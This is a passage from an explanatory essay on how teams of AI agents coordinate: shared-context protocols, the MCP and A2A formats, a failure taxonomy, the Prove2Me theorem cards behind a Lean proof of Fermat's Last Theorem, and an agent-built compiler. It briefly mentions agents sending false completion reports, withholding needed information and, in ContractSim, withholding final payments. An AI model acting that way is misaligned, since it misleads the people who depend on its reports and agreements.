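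An outdated local copy can also mislead an agent. Parakhin's protocol therefore allows only one agent at a time to change a document, requires version numbers to increase, and limits how many steps an agent may work from an outdated copy. Parakhin checked these rules with software that explored about 2,400 possible states of a three-agent system. These rules are a small formal contract about the shared context and do not restrict what the document says.

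Sharing everything between organizations would also reveal private information. If a family's agent and a travel agency exchanged their full histories, the family might reveal the most it would pay, and the agency might reveal its commissions. In CT-Bench, a player bargained better when it could see how much the other player depended on it, so such disclosures can weaken a party's bargaining position.

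*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organization governs all the agents, several organizations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Cognition's advice to share full histories fits the first setting, where one company can already read everything. In the other two, no organization can impose its controls on all the agents.

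### What the common protocols check

Agents with different owners can exchange selected messages over a standard protocol. Under MCP, a tool has a name, a prose description and a schema for its inputs, so software can reject a call that lacks a required field. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that lists its skills in prose, and it reports the status of a task in fixed terms such as "working" or "completed".

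These formats do not ensure that a description is accurate or a report is true. An agent can send a valid message reporting that a hotel booking is complete when it has reserved the wrong night. If its card lists "family-friendly hotels", the other agent has to guess what that includes. The parties have to supply any stricter schema, vocabulary or contract themselves.

The Legal Context Protocol, launched in June 2026 by the American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger, deals with transactions involving AI agents that go wrong. According to The Paypers, payment protocols establish what somebody paid and identity systems establish who acted. The new protocol adds the terms of the agreement, the governing law and a way to settle disputes. It works alongside A2A and several payment protocols, and its founding contributors include Google, IBM and Wayfair.

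The protocol does not prevent a hotel agent from booking the wrong night, but if that happens, the family would know which terms apply and where to complain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found that machines lack a neutral process for matters that a contract leaves open, and the protocol supplies part of one. This process is slower than a runtime check, and a dispute over a cheap booking may cost more than the booking. The launch shows that companies see a need for such terms, but it does not yet show that the terms work.

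### How teams fail in practice

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied the records, or traces, of seven agent systems. Six experts read about 150 traces and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure. They agreed closely (kappa 0.88). A language model then used the list to label 1,642 traces.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
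| design of the system | 44.2% | repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%) |
| misalignment between agents | 32.3% | acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| checking of results | 23.5% | incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

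In one case, an agent knew that a login required a phone number as the username but did not tell the agent that was trying to log in. In another, a team of agents that wrote a chess program checked that the code compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. A precondition on the login would have addressed the first failure, and a test for legal moves would have addressed the second. A program can also detect repeated steps and enforce stopping conditions, but it is harder to write a contract clause against drifting from the task.

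Cemri and colleagues argue that standard message formats such as those of MCP and A2A do not fix misalignment between agents, because it also occurs when agents in the same system communicate in plain language. They attribute it to agents misjudging what information other agents need.

These percentages do not apply to other teams. Ignoring another agent's input made up only 1.9% of failures in this study, but in CooperBench, agents acting as if their partner's plan did not exist accounted for 42% of failed runs. The two studies used different tasks and failure categories, and this one used older models such as GPT-4o.

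Because a single failure may have several causes, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later taxonomy, allows several labels per run. It examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same lapses occur in successful runs.

### Theorem statements as contracts

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem came closer than any of these teams to working under formal contracts. Anthropic reports that in their first attempts, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, an open platform for writing mathematics in Lean.

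DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, attributes the earlier failures to the lack of a shared graph of which theorems depend on which. The group has an interest in the platform, and its claim rests on a before-and-after comparison. The agents also received new supporting software, and about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, came from the failed attempts. The comparison suggests that better organization helped, but it cannot show which part of the organization mattered.

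*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that divides work using cards, one for each theorem. Each card has a formal statement, the definitions it uses and a description in prose. Nobody can change the statement after publication. An agent can prove it from scratch or derive it from the statements on other cards, including those not yet proved.

```
card A     derived from B and C      waiting for C
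card B     proved
card C     open                      any agent may work on it
```

The platform accepts a proof of A only if it proves exactly the statement on A's card. Once C has a proof as well, the platform marks A as proved. The cards therefore serve as contracts. The agent working on A must prove A's statement and may assume those of B and C. It doesn't need to read their proofs or know which agents will write them. An agent can also submit a disproof to warn the others that a statement is false.

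Separating statements from proofs also keeps the agents from getting in each other's way. In earlier projects of this kind, agents edited interdependent files and submitted their changes through a single queue, which became a bottleneck. On Prove2Me, an agent can rewrite the proof of B without affecting A.

The agents rarely had to wait for one another because proofs only accumulate. Under the CALM theorem, this kind of work is safe without coordination. An outdated copy of the graph may list a theorem as open when somebody has just proved it, but a correct proof never becomes incorrect. Minutes after the final theorem closed, one agent still had an old reading that listed it as open, but the error did no harm.

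Checking cards one at a time can miss circular reasoning. If one agent derived A from B and another derived B from A, each derivation could pass, although neither theorem would have a proof. Similarly, if two agents each promise to deliver half of a program only if the other does, both can keep their promises and deliver nothing. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the team therefore planned to recheck the whole tree after the last card closed, including recompiling every proof and confirming that no theorem depended on itself. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines.

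### Who checked the statements

People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2. A program confirmed that this statement matches the version in Lean's main mathematical library. Because the statement uses only elementary arithmetic, the agents' definitions of more advanced concepts did not affect its meaning. If the agents had defined a modular form incorrectly, they might have failed to prove the theorem, but any proof that Lean accepted would still have proved the original goal.

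False lemmas were similarly harmless to the result, since a sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement. But agents could waste days trying to prove one, so others usually reviewed each statement before work on it began. On the last day, a reviewer passed a false lemma, but before anyone had built on it, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about.

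Most mathematical goals depend on more definitions than Fermat's, so on Prove2Me a person must confirm the goal, its definitions and the main intermediate results before a project starts. A separate agent helps by translating each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, as in claimcheck. One translation showed that the statement also covered n = 0. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the statements that AI systems had proved were faithful to their sources. The remaining statements in a project don't need this review because they matter only as steps toward the confirmed ones.

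Another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, lists the groups from which all finite groups are built, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. Stating it requires defining every group on the list, so reviewers have far more to check than for Fermat's Last Theorem. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2024), one participant expected the sporadic groups to be easy to define, because each has a short known description, but much harder to prove anything about. The participant also thought the proof would suit AI because it requires less advanced machinery than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

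### What stayed in prose

The Fermat team still used a lot of ordinary language. People occasionally set priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents kept a shared plan, handed tasks to one another and posted updates and corrections. The descriptions on the cards let the agents search for existing results instead of proving them again.

Much of this prose concerned what to do next, and some of it was wrong. One agent took 2 hours and 16 minutes to finish a step that the plan had estimated would take weeks. Another expected a lemma to take days, although its proof depended on a result that the project had estimated at months. The team could tolerate imprecise language in its plans because a mistake there could send agents to the wrong task but could not make a false theorem count as proved.

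Lean also flagged an ambiguous name. The mathematical library uses Gamma for both a function and a family of groups, and a file that used both meanings failed with the error "Ambiguous term", so the agent had to specify which one it meant. A language model that read the same name in a message would probably have picked the more likely meaning without asking.

### Beyond mathematics

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that 16 agents working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line compiler, which translates C code into processor instructions. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

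A program can test a compiler that agents have built, just as it can check a proof. Yan points out that most impressive demonstrations with many agents have a goal that can be tested this way, but most real software has no such simple criterion. The test is also weaker than a proof, because a compiler that builds Linux correctly may still fail on another program. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that agents do well in software because programs can check their output and errors appear quickly, but struggle in law, where a qualified person has to judge the result.

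Teams outside mathematics can copy some of the method by publishing fixed statements of what each part must do, tracking which parts depend on which, and keeping those statements separate from the discussion of what to do next. AECP, the contract system for software teams, already does much of this with the interfaces between parts of a program. But an interface constrains the code behind it less than a theorem constrains its proof, so other agents can still rely on a part that satisfies its interface but does the wrong thing.

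Failed attempts are also harder to undo in other settings. The Fermat agents used about six billion output tokens and could discard any proof that Lean rejected, but an agent that books the wrong hotel may not get the money back. The Fermat agents also all worked for one company toward one goal, so none of them could gain by breaking an agreement. In ContractSim, the customers' agents did gain by withholding the final payment.
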